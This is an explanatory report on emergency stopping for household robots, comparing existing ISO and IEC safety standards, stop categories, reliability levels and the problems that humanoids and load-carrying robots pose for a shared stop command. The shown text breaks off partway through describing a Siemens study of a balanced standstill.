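# A common emergency stop command for household robots: existing safety rules and the case for an international standard

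## Home robots, emergency stops and what a common stop command would be

A common stop command would be one agreed signal that every household robot, whatever its maker or country, would have to obey by stopping safely. A household robot is any robot that moves or handles things in a home, from a robot vacuum to a humanoid that does chores. No such command exists today, and each maker decides how people stop its robots.

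Suppose a woman is visiting her brother's flat for the first time, and he has gone downstairs. A wheeled robot with two arms is carrying a pan of hot water from the hob to the sink, and his three-year-old has just sat down in its path. The robot does not slow down. The visitor has perhaps two seconds to stop it. She does not know whether it responds to a shouted "stop", or only to "stop" after a name she doesn't know. There may be a button on its chest, on its back or under a cover, or the only control may be an app on her brother's phone. She could grab the arm holding the pan, but that could spill the water. She has not read the manual and has no account with the manufacturer, and what she learned from her own robot at home may not apply to this one.

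### Robots in homes in late 2026

Most robots in homes are still small machines that stay on the floor. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted almost 34.2 million consumer service robots sold in 2025, mainly domestic robots for the mass market, up 37% on the year before (*Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). The sample of suppliers changes from year to year, so the count is better evidence of the market's size than of its growth. The same release puts worldwide sales of full-size humanoids (above 140 cm) at about 7,000, for commercial and professional work. The federation's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) lists only 536 sales in 2024 of robots that care for people at home.

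The larger machines are arriving in small batches. The American company 1X has taken pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid for household chores. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported full production at a Californian factory, with the first private deliveries planned by the end of the year. NEO is about 1.65 m tall and weighs just under 30 kg. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* lists a claimed lifting capacity of 70 kg, a carrying capacity of about 25 kg, and a price of at least $20,000 or roughly $500 a month. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026) notes that NEO walks on two legs, whereas 1X's earlier robot Eve rolled on wheels.

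In Wuhan, the SeeLight S1, a wheeled humanoid robot, heats food in a microwave and loads a dishwasher. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported in June that a first batch of 100 had entered household testing. A day later, *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (People's Daily Online, 2026) described the 100-robot trial as a plan for the third quarter, so it is unclear how many families had one by the summer. UBTech's U1, a companion robot with silicone skin, was reaching Chinese homes by July (Chang, 2026, *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*). Price will not keep such robots rare for long. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3, a $1,688 humanoid whose San Francisco maker planned a second batch of 100 for the autumn. *Robotics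 companies eye homes as potential market* (China Daily, 2026) mentions a small robot, 88 cm tall and weighing 15 kg, that fits in a backpack.

A stop rule needs to account for what each type of robot does when its motors stop. A robot vacuum stays where it is. A wheeled robot with arms usually stays upright, but a raised arm may sink unless a brake holds it, and whatever is in the gripper may fall. A two-legged humanoid is dynamically stable, which means it needs power and active control just to stand. The robot's speed also matters. IEC's *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use* (2025), a set of test methods that expressly excludes safety, covers wheeled robots up to 1.75 m tall moving at up to 1.5 m/s. At that speed, a robot travels three metres in the visitor's two seconds.

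### Switching off, protective stops and emergency stops

An owner switches a robot off in the ordinary way when the work is finished. Before shutting down, the robot may complete its task, return to its dock and save its map, and it has no guaranteed response time.

A protective stop is one the machine triggers itself, for example when a sensor detects a person too close. The robot in the flat should have made one when the child sat down, and the visitor has a problem because it did not.

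An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers with a single action to avert or reduce an existing or emerging danger. According to *stop and emergency stop function*, a guide from the motor drive maker Kollmorgen, it must always be available, and the user must understand instantly how to work it, without consulting instructions. On a factory floor, a red button on a yellow background largely meets that demand, but a visitor to a home with a robot has no equivalent.

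Engineers treat the emergency stop as a backup. *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to safe machine controls from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers, classes it as a "complementary" measure. It should take effect when guards and sensors have failed or someone has bypassed them, and it must never weaken them. A common stop command would also be a backup, so manufacturers would still need to build robots that detect a child on the floor.

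How a machine stops is separate from who triggers the stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the servo motor maker JVL restates in one of its manuals.

- **Stop category 0** removes power from the motors at once, and the machine coasts or drops to rest. For a robot vacuum this is fine: the wheels and brush lose power and it halts within a few centimetres.
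- **Stop category 1** brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power. A wheeled robot carrying a pan would brake smoothly, bring its arms to rest with the pan level, apply its brakes and only then cut the current.
- **Stop category 2** is also a controlled stop, but power stays on afterwards. A humanoid halfway across the kitchen would plant both feet and stand still, with its leg motors working to keep it balanced.

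An emergency stop under the same standard must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment, and it must override every other function in every mode, as JVL also states. This rules out category 2, which keeps the power on, and so creates a problem for a humanoid that falls when it loses power.

### How reliable a stop has to be

Functional safety is the discipline of showing that a safety function, such as an emergency stop, will work when needed, with a stated limit on its failures. Machine builders usually express that limit as a performance level (PL), which runs from a to e in the standard ISO 13849-1. The IEC's parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), runs from 1 to 3 for machinery. Both measure the average probability per hour of a failure that prevents the function from protecting people. DGUV gives the band for PL c as 10⁻⁶ to just under 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour,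 which lies within SIL 1. The band for PL d is 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶, the same as SIL 2.

These failure rates are low for one robot, but the failures add up for a product that sells in the millions. A robot that is powered all year runs for 8,760 hours. At the weak end of PL d, its stop function would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. A million such robots would have about one dangerous failure an hour, or 8,760 a year. At the weak end of PL c, they would have about 26,000 a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a failed stop function matters only if someone tries to use it before a self-test or a repair finds the fault. Even so, these totals are a reason to take the choice between PL c and PL d seriously.

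The figure applies to the whole chain from the signal to the motors, and the failure rates of the links add up. DGUV gives the example of a machine with twenty emergency stop buttons and fifty drives. The designer counts one button, the control logic, and those drives that could injure a person standing in the most dangerous place. If a robot arm has seven joints and each joint's drive fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the drives together contribute 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is most of what PL d allows, and it doesn't yet include the button or the control logic.

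To choose the performance level (PL), a designer following ISO 13849-1 can ask how severe the injury could be, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Exposure counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. A family living with a robot could easily exceed these limits. If the injury could also be irreversible and escape is scarcely possible, the required level is PL e, the strictest. An emergency stop is a complementary measure, which by definition does not require a particular PL, but DGUV concludes that the standard's requirements ultimately apply to it as well, because people expect the stop to work when everything else has failed.

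Both scales developed around devices such as buttons and light curtains. A speech recogniser with no faulty components can still miss a word shouted over an extractor fan, and a calculation of component failures does not account for this kind of error.

### Who writes the standards, and when they bind

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the international standards for robots and machinery. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes those for electrical appliances and for the electrical equipment of machines, such as IEC 60204-1. The members of both are national bodies, which send experts, comment on drafts and vote. These bodies often publish their own editions of the finished standards. For example, the "DS/EN 60204-1" in JVL's manual is the Danish edition of the European edition of IEC 60204-1.

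ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, has 33 participating members and a secretariat at the Swedish Institute for Standards. It covers all robots except toys and military ones. Separate working groups deal with the safety of service robots, with dynamically stable robots and with communication between mobile robots. A common stop command for home robots would need contributions from all three groups, but the titles of the last two refer only to industrial robots. The IEC's TC 61 handles the safety of household appliances, including robot vacuums. The two committees have access to each other's documents, which helps, but a joint text would require more than that. ISO and the IEC began work in 2012 on merging their two overlapping standards on safe machine controls, but ISO's machinery safety committee abandoned it in October 2015, according to DGUV.

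Machinery safety standards come in three types:

- **Type A** standards set out basic concepts for all machines. ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction, is the main one.
- **Type B** standards deal with one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. ISO 13849-1 is an example, and so is ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015).
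- **Type C** standards cover a particular machine or family of machines, such as service robots, and take precedence where they depart from the general ones.

Drafters could specify a common stop command in a type B standard for every machine that moves in a home, or in matching clauses in each type C standard. The second option would require persuading more committees, and a gap in any one standard would leave some robots out.

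None of these documents is binding until a law refers to it or a buyer, such as a retailer, care provider or insurer, demands it. In the EU, a European standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Official Journal cites it. A manufacturer who meets that standard is presumed to comply with the law, but may prove compliance another way. Voluntary standards can still be widely used. In a survey that ISO and the IEC ran in 2012 and 2013, about 90% of 715 respondents used ISO 13849-1.

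In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind humanoid technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer dealt with standardisation.

### Four things a common stop command could mean

People who favour "a universal stop" for robots may mean quite different things by it, and a draft standard will be hard to test unless it specifies which one is required.

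A common stop command could mean **one word or gesture**, such as "stop" or a raised palm. A visitor could use it from across the room with nothing in her hands. Every robot, including the cheapest vacuum, would then need a microphone or a camera, and enough computing power to recognise the signal.

A common stop command could be **one button** with the same look and position on every robot. This option is the closest to factory practice and the easiest to fit into the reliability calculations above. But the visitor would have to walk towards the danger to press it, and it is unclear what "the same position" means for both a disc-shaped robot ten centimetres high and a humanoid as tall as she is.

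A common stop command could be **one radio message** that robots of every brand accept, sent from a phone, a wall switch or a pendant. A single press could halt several robots at once. A visitor would need the sender within reach, and the message would have to be limited so that it didn't halt the robots next door.

Or it could mean **one required behaviour**, whatever the signal. The rule would set how quickly the robot must stop, what it does with a load, and the safe state it must reach and hold, in which it endangers nobody. A person would have to deliberately reset the robot before it could start again. Such a rule would not specify how the visitor calls for the stop, but without one, the same shouted word might make one robot freeze and another collapse onto the child.

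Standards bodies, governments and researchers have worked separately on the parts of a common stop command. They have made the most progress on buttons and stopping behaviour, which published machinery standards already cover in general terms. For home robots, shared words, gestures and cross-brand radio messages are still mostly found in drafts, national plans and research. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that anyone has formally proposed an international standard for a common stop command covering all household robots.

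## What existing safety standards require of a stop

A common stop command can build on existing standards. Two general standards set detailed and fairly strict rules for how an emergency stop must behave on almost any machine, and a handful of narrower ones determine which robots those rules apply to and with what changes. The narrower standards cause most of the difficulty, because different committees cover robot vacuums, wheeled robots with arms, and humanoids, and several of the texts are still drafts. ISO and the IEC sell their standards, and the free previews often give only the scope and clause headings. A drafter will therefore have to buy the standards to read the clauses on stopping before adopting or departing from them.

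### The general rules: ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1

ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, is in its third edition, published in 2015. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. ISO has had it under periodic review since October 2025, so national bodies can ask for changes.

A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. A stop button in the maker's app doesn't meet this requirement, because the person has to find a phone, unlock it, open the app and press the button. Shouting "stop" is a single action. Saying the robot's name followed by "stop" is arguably one as well, provided the person can say both without pausing. If the robot chimes after hearing its name and only then listens for the command, the person has to act twice.

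An emergency stop overrides everything else the machine is doing, but it must not disable other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people. A robot that has closed its gripper on someone's wrist should therefore still be able to let go after the stop.

Once triggered, the stop must hold until someone deliberately resets it by hand, and until then no start command may have any effect on the stopped operations. If the brother in the earlier example taps "resume" on a notification downstairs before the reset, nothing should happen. The reset itself must not set the machine moving. According to a seller's summary of the standard, the instructions must also tell people to inspect the machine before they reset it.

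The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 made manual reset compulsory and required emergency stop devices to latch mechanically, so that a button stays down after someone presses it. Under the 2015 text, a person resets the function by disengaging that device, for example by twisting the button until it springs out. This rule is hard to apply to a spoken or gestured stop. A shout meets the single-action rule but leaves nothing to disengage. The standard also defines an emergency stop device as a "manually actuated control device", a description that hardly fits a microphone. A maker could therefore offer a voice stop as an extra but would probably still need a physical control for the emergency stop itself. Drafters who want a shouted word to count as an emergency stop will have to amend ISO 13850 or write an exception into a robot standard.

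The standard also requires the stop to halt hazardous movements in an appropriate manner, without creating additional hazards and without further action by anyone. The designer must ensure that a person deciding whether to use the stop doesn't need to consider its effects. This second rule may be the most useful one in the standard for a visitor to an unfamiliar home. The visitor should not have to work out whether stopping the robot will spill a pan, because the manufacturer should have worked that out before selling it.

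Each emergency stop device also has a span of control, which is the part of the machinery it stops. The default is the whole machine, but a device may instead cover a section of a machine or a group of machines. Where there are several spans, people must be able to tell them apart. The designer sets a span partly by what is visible and by whether a person could recognise the danger, for instance by sight or sound. This is manageable with buttons, but no designer chooses the span of a shouted word, which stops every robot in earshot that recognises it, perhaps including one that is steadying an elderly neighbour next door. ISO 13850 allows smaller spans because stopping all linked machinery at once can create new hazards.

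IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical details. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, summarises the stop categories in the 2019 German edition much as JVL did. It adds that the machine may not start until people have unlocked and acknowledged every emergency stop device assigned to it. If two people press different buttons, the machine may not start after only one is released.

Leuze also gives PL c as the minimum reliability for the function, while DGUV's guide gives no level. However reliable an emergency stop is, ISO 13850 does not allow a maker to use it in place of safeguards.

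Under the two standards, the manufacturer chooses the stop category, how hard the robot brakes and the shutdown sequence. It may also add a movement, such as reversing, which ISO 13850 permits but does not specify. Two robots could therefore both conform and still respond quite differently to the same press of a button.

### Service robots: ISO 13482 and its revision

The ISO robot standard that matters most for the home is ISO 13482. Its edition in force, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers three kinds of "personal care robot". Mobile servant robots move around to perform serving tasks, such as handling objects. Physical assistant robots, such as exoskeletons, support a person's own movements, and person carrier robots transport people. The standard excludes toys, medical robots, industrial robots and anything that travels faster than 20 km/h. It also does not apply to robots manufactured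 before its publication, so a common stop command that followed this model would not cover older robots in people's homes.

ISO 13482 is a type C standard, so it takes precedence where it differs from ISO 13850 or IEC 60204-1. It lists both as normative references, meaning documents that are needed to apply it. A manufacturer following ISO 13482 therefore starts from the general rules in those two standards and checks clause 6.2, "Robot stopping", for any changes. Separate clauses cover stability control, user interfaces and manual control devices.

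The standard's 2014 edition defines an operator as a person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot, and a user as either the operator or the person who benefits from the robot's service. It defines a command device as one that lets an operator or a user control the robot. The visitor in the flat is neither an operator nor a user. The standard does require the maker to protect her as an "exposed person", and to allow for people's different levels of knowledge and experience when identifying hazards. But it has no term for a bystander who gives the robot an order, and a common stop command would need one.

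The same edition ranks three ways of reducing risk: inherently safe design first, then safeguards and other protective measures, and last the information that comes with the product. The stated reason is that safeguards can fail and people may not follow instructions. By that reasoning, a stop that works only for people who have read the manual is a weak measure. This is one of the better arguments for a common signal, and it already has support in a published standard.

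ISO marked the 2014 edition for revision in July 2021. National bodies voted on the enquiry draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), between August and November 2024. The draft widens the scope from personal care robots to service robots, whether stationary, mobile or worn, and covers professional as well as personal use. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts.

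The draft also narrows the standard's scope, which matters for a common command. It still excludes toys, and now also excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards, such as robot vacuums. A seller's summary of the final draft, listed as ISO's *Robotics*, includes vacuuming robots and lawn mowers among the products covered, but this contradicts the scope in the enquiry draft. A drafter should rely on the scope. If a robot has several intended uses and one of them falls within the scope, the standard applies, so it would cover a humanoid that both vacuums and cooks.

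Several clause headings in the draft correspond closely to the problems of a common stop command:

- Clause 6.2 deals with robot stopping, including stopping functions and braking, and clause 6.3 with interlocks on starting and restarting.
- Clause 6.10 deals with moving a robot in an emergency, for example when it has stopped in a doorway.
- Clause 6.12.4 covers a single command device for several robots, and clause 6.12.5 several command devices.
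- Clause 6.12.6 covers cableless or detachable command devices, and clause 6.12.7 protection against unauthorised use.

The last two will conflict in any draft of a common command. Protection against unauthorised use normally prevents a stranger's device from controlling the robot, but a common stop is meant to let a stranger halt it. Clause 6.12 would be a natural place to separate the right to stop a robot from the right to do anything else with it.

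No heading in the draft mentions speech or gestures, and the definitions also suggest hardware controls. The draft defines a manual control device as a "human operated device connected into the control circuit", and a command device as one or more of these on a panel or housing. It covers reliability in more detail. A normative annex, which makers must follow, sets performance requirements for safety functions over about seventeen pages. A second annex gives an example of how to derive the required PL or SIL from the severity of the harm, its probability and the chance of avoiding it. The normative annex could set a stricter level for a home robot's stop than the general minimum of PL c.

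The draft cites the 2015 edition of ISO 13850 by date, so under ISO's rules only that edition applies. If the current review of ISO 13850 led to a new edition that accepted spoken stops, the change would not apply to service robots until the robotics committee updated its reference.

The revision has moved slowly since the vote. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and the project page, ISO's *Robotics*, still gives that stage and describes the text as under development. Intertek's webinar notice, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, refers to an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard", but no standards body has confirmed that the European edition is out. The European catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics* (2024) lists a publication date of 22 March 2026 next to the status "Not Published", so the date was probably a target. As of early December 2026, the 2014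 edition is still the one to cite.

Intertek, which tests and certifies products, lists UL 3300 among the North American requirements that makers of service robots should align with. Intertek's notice doesn't describe the standard's provisions on stopping, so a drafter who wants one command to work in both North America and Europe will need to compare the full texts of the standards.

### Household appliances: IEC 60335-2-2 and IEC 63682

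Household appliances have their own safety standards, the IEC 60335 series. It has a general part for all household appliances and many particular parts, each for one type of product. Robot vacuums come under IEC 60335-2-2, which covers vacuum cleaners and automatic battery-operated cleaners for household use. ISO's 2024 draft and the IEC's plans for other home robots both leave robot vacuums under that standard.

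Those plans began with an IEC proposal, *Household and similar electrical appliances*, for a new part on robots and mobile robots used indoors. Its stated purpose was to deal with manual products that manufacturers were making increasingly autonomous. It excluded robot vacuums, robot lawn mowers and the personal care robots of ISO 13482, and IEC promised not to overlap with the work of ISO's robotics committee. That would leave something like a cooking appliance with a moving arm or a window-cleaning robot.

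The project, previously numbered IEC 60335-2-123, is now IEC 63682. It has reached the committee draft for vote, the stage at which national committees comment and vote on a full text. BSI published the British version, *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), on 23 January. DIN published the German version, *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), in May, with objections due by 15 July.

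According to DIN's summary, the scope covers the hazards of applying robotic technology to household appliances "that are encountered by all persons", which would include visitors as well as owners and users. The voltage limits are 250 V for single-phase appliances and 480 V for others, including battery-powered ones, so they are unlikely to exclude a humanoid robot. The summary doesn't mention stopping or exclusions.

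It is therefore unclear whether the new standard still excludes robots covered by ISO 13482. The 2024 ISO draft excludes products covered by several IEC standards, but not those covered by IEC 63682. Unless the committees have since settled the boundary, a wheeled kitchen robot could fall under both standards and have to satisfy two clauses on stopping. If only one clause allowed a controlled stop with the power still on, the manufacturer would have to design for the stricter clause or argue that only one standard applied.

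### Robots that balance: ISO 25785-1

IEEE (2025), the professional association for electrical engineers, noted in a report on humanoid standards that most existing robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or statically stable, meaning they stay upright without actively balancing.

ISO is writing a standard for dynamically stable robots, but only for workplaces. The committee draft of ISO 25785-1, *Robotics*, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. An industrial environment is a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. The scope leaves out robots in non-industrial environments, including consumer and household robots, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

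The scope has other limits that would matter if it were extended to the home. It excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that a remote worker steers the whole time. It also excludes the hazards of handling inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acids. A pan of boiling water, an ordinary load in a kitchen, poses a milder form of the same problem.

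According to the original project proposal, which BSI posted, ISO had no safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots, published or in development. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. Novanta supplies components to robot makers and takes part in the working group. The committee draft is now out for consultation, and a second part, on integrating these robots into particular applications, is to follow separately. DIN's *Robotics* records a parallel European project that began on 9 January 2026.

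The standard for balancing robots refers household machines to ISO 13482. ISO 13482 covers them, and its revision has clauses on mechanical stability, instability while carrying loads, and stability control, but it is meant for service robots of every shape. The same humanoid could therefore be subject to more specific stop rules in a warehouse than in a living room.

### A vacuum, a wheeled robot and a humanoid

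Suppose the brother's flat contains all three. IEC 60335-2-2 covers the robot vacuum. Under ISO 13850's general logic, its maker could plausibly argue that an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, because the machine is light, slow and easy to pick up. This exemption is sensible today, but it becomes a problem for a common stop command, which would have to reach a product that may have no emergency stop. If the drafters exempt vacuums, visitors must learn which robots respond to the command, but including vacuums would add cost to the cheapest robots on the market for very little gain in safety.

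The current rules are most useful for the wheeled robot with arms, which is a mobile servant robot under ISO 13482 and would stay in scope under the revision. Unless clause 6.2 specifies otherwise, the robot needs a category 0 or category 1 emergency stop that works with one action, overrides its task and holds until someone resets it. The stop must not create additional hazards, so category 0, which cuts the power at once, would be hard to justify if the arm then sank and tipped hot water onto the child. That leaves category 1. Even if the robot meets these requirements, the visitor may not know where the button is.

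The humanoid also falls under ISO 13482 when it works in a home, and it meets the general rules badly. If it topples once the stop has cut its power, it arguably breaks the rule against additional hazards, however gently it stopped beforehand. Its maker has three ways out, and each has a cost:

- The maker can design the robot to sit or kneel before the power goes, which takes time and floor space.
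- It can rely on any exception in ISO 13482, which as a type C standard is free to allow a powered stop.
- It can claim ISO 13850's exemption on the ground that an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

The third would be a bad outcome, because the heaviest and strongest robot in the flat would then be the one without an emergency stop. A drafter could prevent this with one sentence stating that loss of balance is never a reason to omit the emergency stop.

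ISO's *Safety requirements common to industrial and service robotics*, a proposal for a new type B standard, says that existing robot standards have "both gaps and overlaps", which cause confusion about new kinds of robot. The resulting project, ISO 25874, reached a second working draft in April 2026, according to ISO's *Robotics*. Its scope excludes service robots covered by ISO 13482, so a common stop clause there would not cover the wheeled robot or the humanoid. A common stop command would currently need matching clauses in ISO 13482, IEC 60335-2-2 and probably IEC 63682, and ISO and IEC revise their standards on different schedules.

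The table compares the standards. Leaving aside IEEE 2899.2, which covers speech control, the closest they come to a shared signal is the red button and the clauses on cableless controls in ISO 13850 and the ISO 13482 draft. Nothing in the public scopes, summaries or clause headings points to a word, gesture or radio message that robots of different brands would all have to accept.

| Standard | Stage in early December 2026 | Home robots in scope | What is public about stopping | Common word, gesture or radio message |
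|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Published 2015; under review | Any, unless an emergency stop would not reduce the risk | One action, top priority, manual reset, no new hazards | None; assumes a manual device |
| IEC 60204-1 | Published | Electrical equipment of machines generally | Emergency stop in category 0 or 1; Leuze gives PL c as the minimum | None shown |
| ISO 13482:2014 | In force; under revision | Mobile servant robots, including wheeled robots and humanoids | Clause on robot stopping; refers to ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 | None shown |
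| ISO 13482 revision | Final draft registered July 2025; unpublished | Service robots; the 2024 draft excludes toys, robot vacuums and mowers | Clauses on stopping, restart, shared and cableless command devices | None in the clause headings |
| IEC 60335-2-2 | Published | Robot vacuums | Scope only | None shown |
| IEC 63682 | Committee draft for vote, 2026 | Indoor household robots; boundary with ISO 13482 unclear | Scope only | None shown |
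| UL 3300 | In use in North America | Service robots | Not in Intertek's notice | None shown |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | None; industrial balancing robots only | Scope only | None shown |

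## Deciding what the robot must do when told to stop

A common stop command needs an agreed result as well as an agreed signal. On most machinery, the motors lose power, and the machine comes to rest and stays there. Some robots already depart from this, and someone who had learned one of the following three stops would be wrong about the other two. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button*, a manual page for a wheeled robot, describes a stop that halts the drive motors but maintains their torque so that the robot doesn't slide down a slope. The RBQ, a four-legged robot, has two emergency controls. According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, the button on its rear puts all the joints into high damping, so they resist movement, though the robot may still settle to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to every motor. The legs do not lock afterwards, and the robot can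 slide, roll or fall on stairs or a slippery floor.

### Five robots and three stop categories

The table shows what each stop category would do to five robots when someone calls for a stop. The entries are for ordinary designs, and a brake or a self-locking gripper can change some of them.

| Robot when the command arrives | Category 0: power cut at once | Category 1: controlled stop, then power cut | Category 2: controlled stop, power kept on | Safest state |
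|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaning a floor | Halts within centimetres | Halts almost as soon | Halts, but software still controls live motors | At rest, motors off |
| Arm pressing on a person | Brakes lock the arm against the person, or an unbraked arm sinks | Ends the same way | Motors may keep pressing, but can also back off | Force released, arm still and clear of the person |
| Humanoid in mid-step | Falls | Finishes the step and stands, then falls unless it sits or kneels first | Finishes the step and stands | Balanced on both feet, then sitting or kneeling once there is room |
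| Wheeled robot carrying boiling water | May stop with a jolt; arm or gripper may give way | Stops smoothly; brakes and gripper must then hold without power | Stops smoothly and holds the pan level | Stationary, with the pan level and firmly held |
| Robot holding up a frail person | May drop the person | Holds, then may drop the person when the power goes | Keeps holding | Still, with the person supported until someone takes over |

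For the vacuum, cutting the power is enough.

An arm should not simply freeze when told to stop, because it may be trapping someone. Suppose a robot reaching into a cupboard has pinned a person's forearm against the shelf. A category 0 stop removes the motor torque, but many arms have brakes that clamp when the current fails, and these would keep the forearm pinned. Under category 2, a controller that tries to hold its position may keep pushing. The arm should first release the force, for instance by backing up a few centimetres along the path it took, and then stay still. This depends on working software and force sensors, so it would help if a person could also push the arm aside with the power off. However, an arm that moves freely without power also drops whatever it is carrying.

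Humanoids can pinch people, though pinching is not the most common hazard in the evidence so far. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 hazardous events between people and humanoids from research papers, industrial demonstration reports and online videos. The largest group was 18 falls onto a person. Another 12 were crushes or pinches during a handover, 11 were dropped objects or tools, and six were mishaps while stopping or restarting. The tasks were industrial and the events were not a random sample, so they illustrate what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

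A humanoid in mid-step has one foot on the ground and its weight moving towards the place where the other foot will land. If it loses power then, it falls. Current humanoids average 163 cm and 66 kg, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of an IEEE study group, and one that collapsed could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person. If a robot of that height toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would reach the floor at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. The study group assumes that a robot with its joints locked would generally be unstable too, so the robot has to put its foot down before it stops. Engineers have worked on this for at least twenty years. *Emergent stop for humanoid robots* (Tanaka, Takubo and colleagues, 2006) describes a method that changes a walking robot's planned balance in real time, by an amount that depends on when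 the stop command arrives.

The robot carrying boiling water can spill it by stopping too hard, because the water climbs towards the front rim as the pan slows. If a robot moving at 1.5 m/s with a pan 20 cm across brakes evenly to a halt in 0.3 seconds, it travels just over 20 cm and the water rises about 5 cm at the rim. If it takes one second, the water rises only 1.5 cm, but the robot travels 75 cm, which may be further than the distance to the child. Sloshing would increase both rises. It is better to carry the pan slowly. At 0.5 m/s, a robot stopping in 0.3 seconds travels less than 8 cm and the water rises less than 2 cm.

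The robot must also keep its grip when it stops. Prather and Keller's study group quotes a technical report on robot grippers, ISO/TR 20218-1, which says that loss of power should not lead to loss of the load. Setting the pan down afterwards is also risky. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) gives the example of a humanoid in a kindergarten that puts a can 2 cm from the edge of a table. A child running past bumps the table, and the can falls. The paper's remedy is a 10 cm safety margin. With boiling water in the pan and a child on the floor, the robot should probably keep holding the pan until an adult has moved the child.

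The fifth robot has lifted a frail man halfway from his bed to a wheelchair. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) uses this kind of transfer to distinguish the decision to withdraw a robot's permission to continue from the decision to physically stop it. In the paper's scheme, the robot slows down, brings the person to a supported position and asks a qualified human to take over. If nobody does so in time, it makes a controlled stop. The preprint, from the company Wybe Labs, includes no test data, but the order of steps is sensible when the robot's own monitoring has found a problem.

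It works less well when the man himself shouts "stop" because the robot's grip is hurting him. The robot would be ignoring him if it finished the transfer, but it would drop him if it let go. The safest response is to stop the transfer, ease any force that isn't needed to support him, and keep holding him until he or a helper chooses where he should go. Eide and Holt also allow for an immediate power cut after a collision or excessive force, whatever the robot is doing, but that rule would need an exception for this robot.

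### When the safe state needs power

The humanoid, the robot with the pan and the robot holding the man may all need power after they have stopped, but emergency stop rules call for the power to be cut eventually. If a robot has a stable base, brakes and self-locking grippers can hold its arm and load without power. A biped has no such brake to keep it standing, so it has to sit, kneel or lie down before the power is cut.

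In 2025 Melonee Wise, chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told a trade show session that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability" (Tech Briefs, 2025). Makers have two broad ways to provide it. They can let the stopped robot fall and make the fall less harmful, or keep it standing and try to show that it will reliably stay upright.

Research on robot falls mostly aims to protect the robot. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to limit the damage to itself when it falls. A small neural network monitors the robot's tilt and joint movements, and when it predicts an unavoidable fall, a second learned controller takes over. Peak contact forces were 68.3% lower than in unprotected falls. But the training penalised a blow to the head or hands 2,000 times as heavily as one to the torso or thighs, based on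 each part's replacement cost and importance to the robot's functions. The training had no penalty for landing on a person, so a robot trained this way may learn to land on its torso even when a child is underneath.

Padding can also make falls safer. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, a 2026 study of a life-size humanoid, included falls caused by a loss of power in its tests. Soft protectors reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 MPa of pressure from 674.8 to 142.6 cm². They would presumably also help anyone the robot landed on, but the tests measured pressure on the robot, not injury to a person. Padding also would not reduce the weight of a 66 kg robot lying on someone's chest.

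Prather and Keller's study group suggests that a humanoid near people should stand so that, if it lost power, it would fall away from them. As an illustration, the group describes a clear zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. For an average humanoid, this is a circle more than 3 m across, and few kitchens have that much free space. If there are people on both sides of the robot, it may have no safe direction to fall.

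### The Siemens study of a balanced standstill

The other approach is to keep the robot on its feet. The most detailed safety assessment of it so far, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, August 2026), treats a balanced stand as the safe state. The researchers work at Siemens, which makes industrial safety controllers, and wanted to see how much safety they could achieve with ordinary certified parts.

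Their Unitree G1 moved a one-inch cube between two points along a conveyor, in a workspace of 3 m by 1.5 m. The safety chain had three parts:

- **Detection:** a light curtain across the open side registered a person entering, or someone pressed an emergency stop button.
- **Evaluation:** a safety-rated controller decided that the robot must stop, and kept that decision in force until a person acknowledged it.
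- **Reaction:** the controller sent a stop message by radio, software on the robot's own computer received it, and the robot's walking controller brought it to a stand. If messages stopped arriving, a timer triggered the same response.

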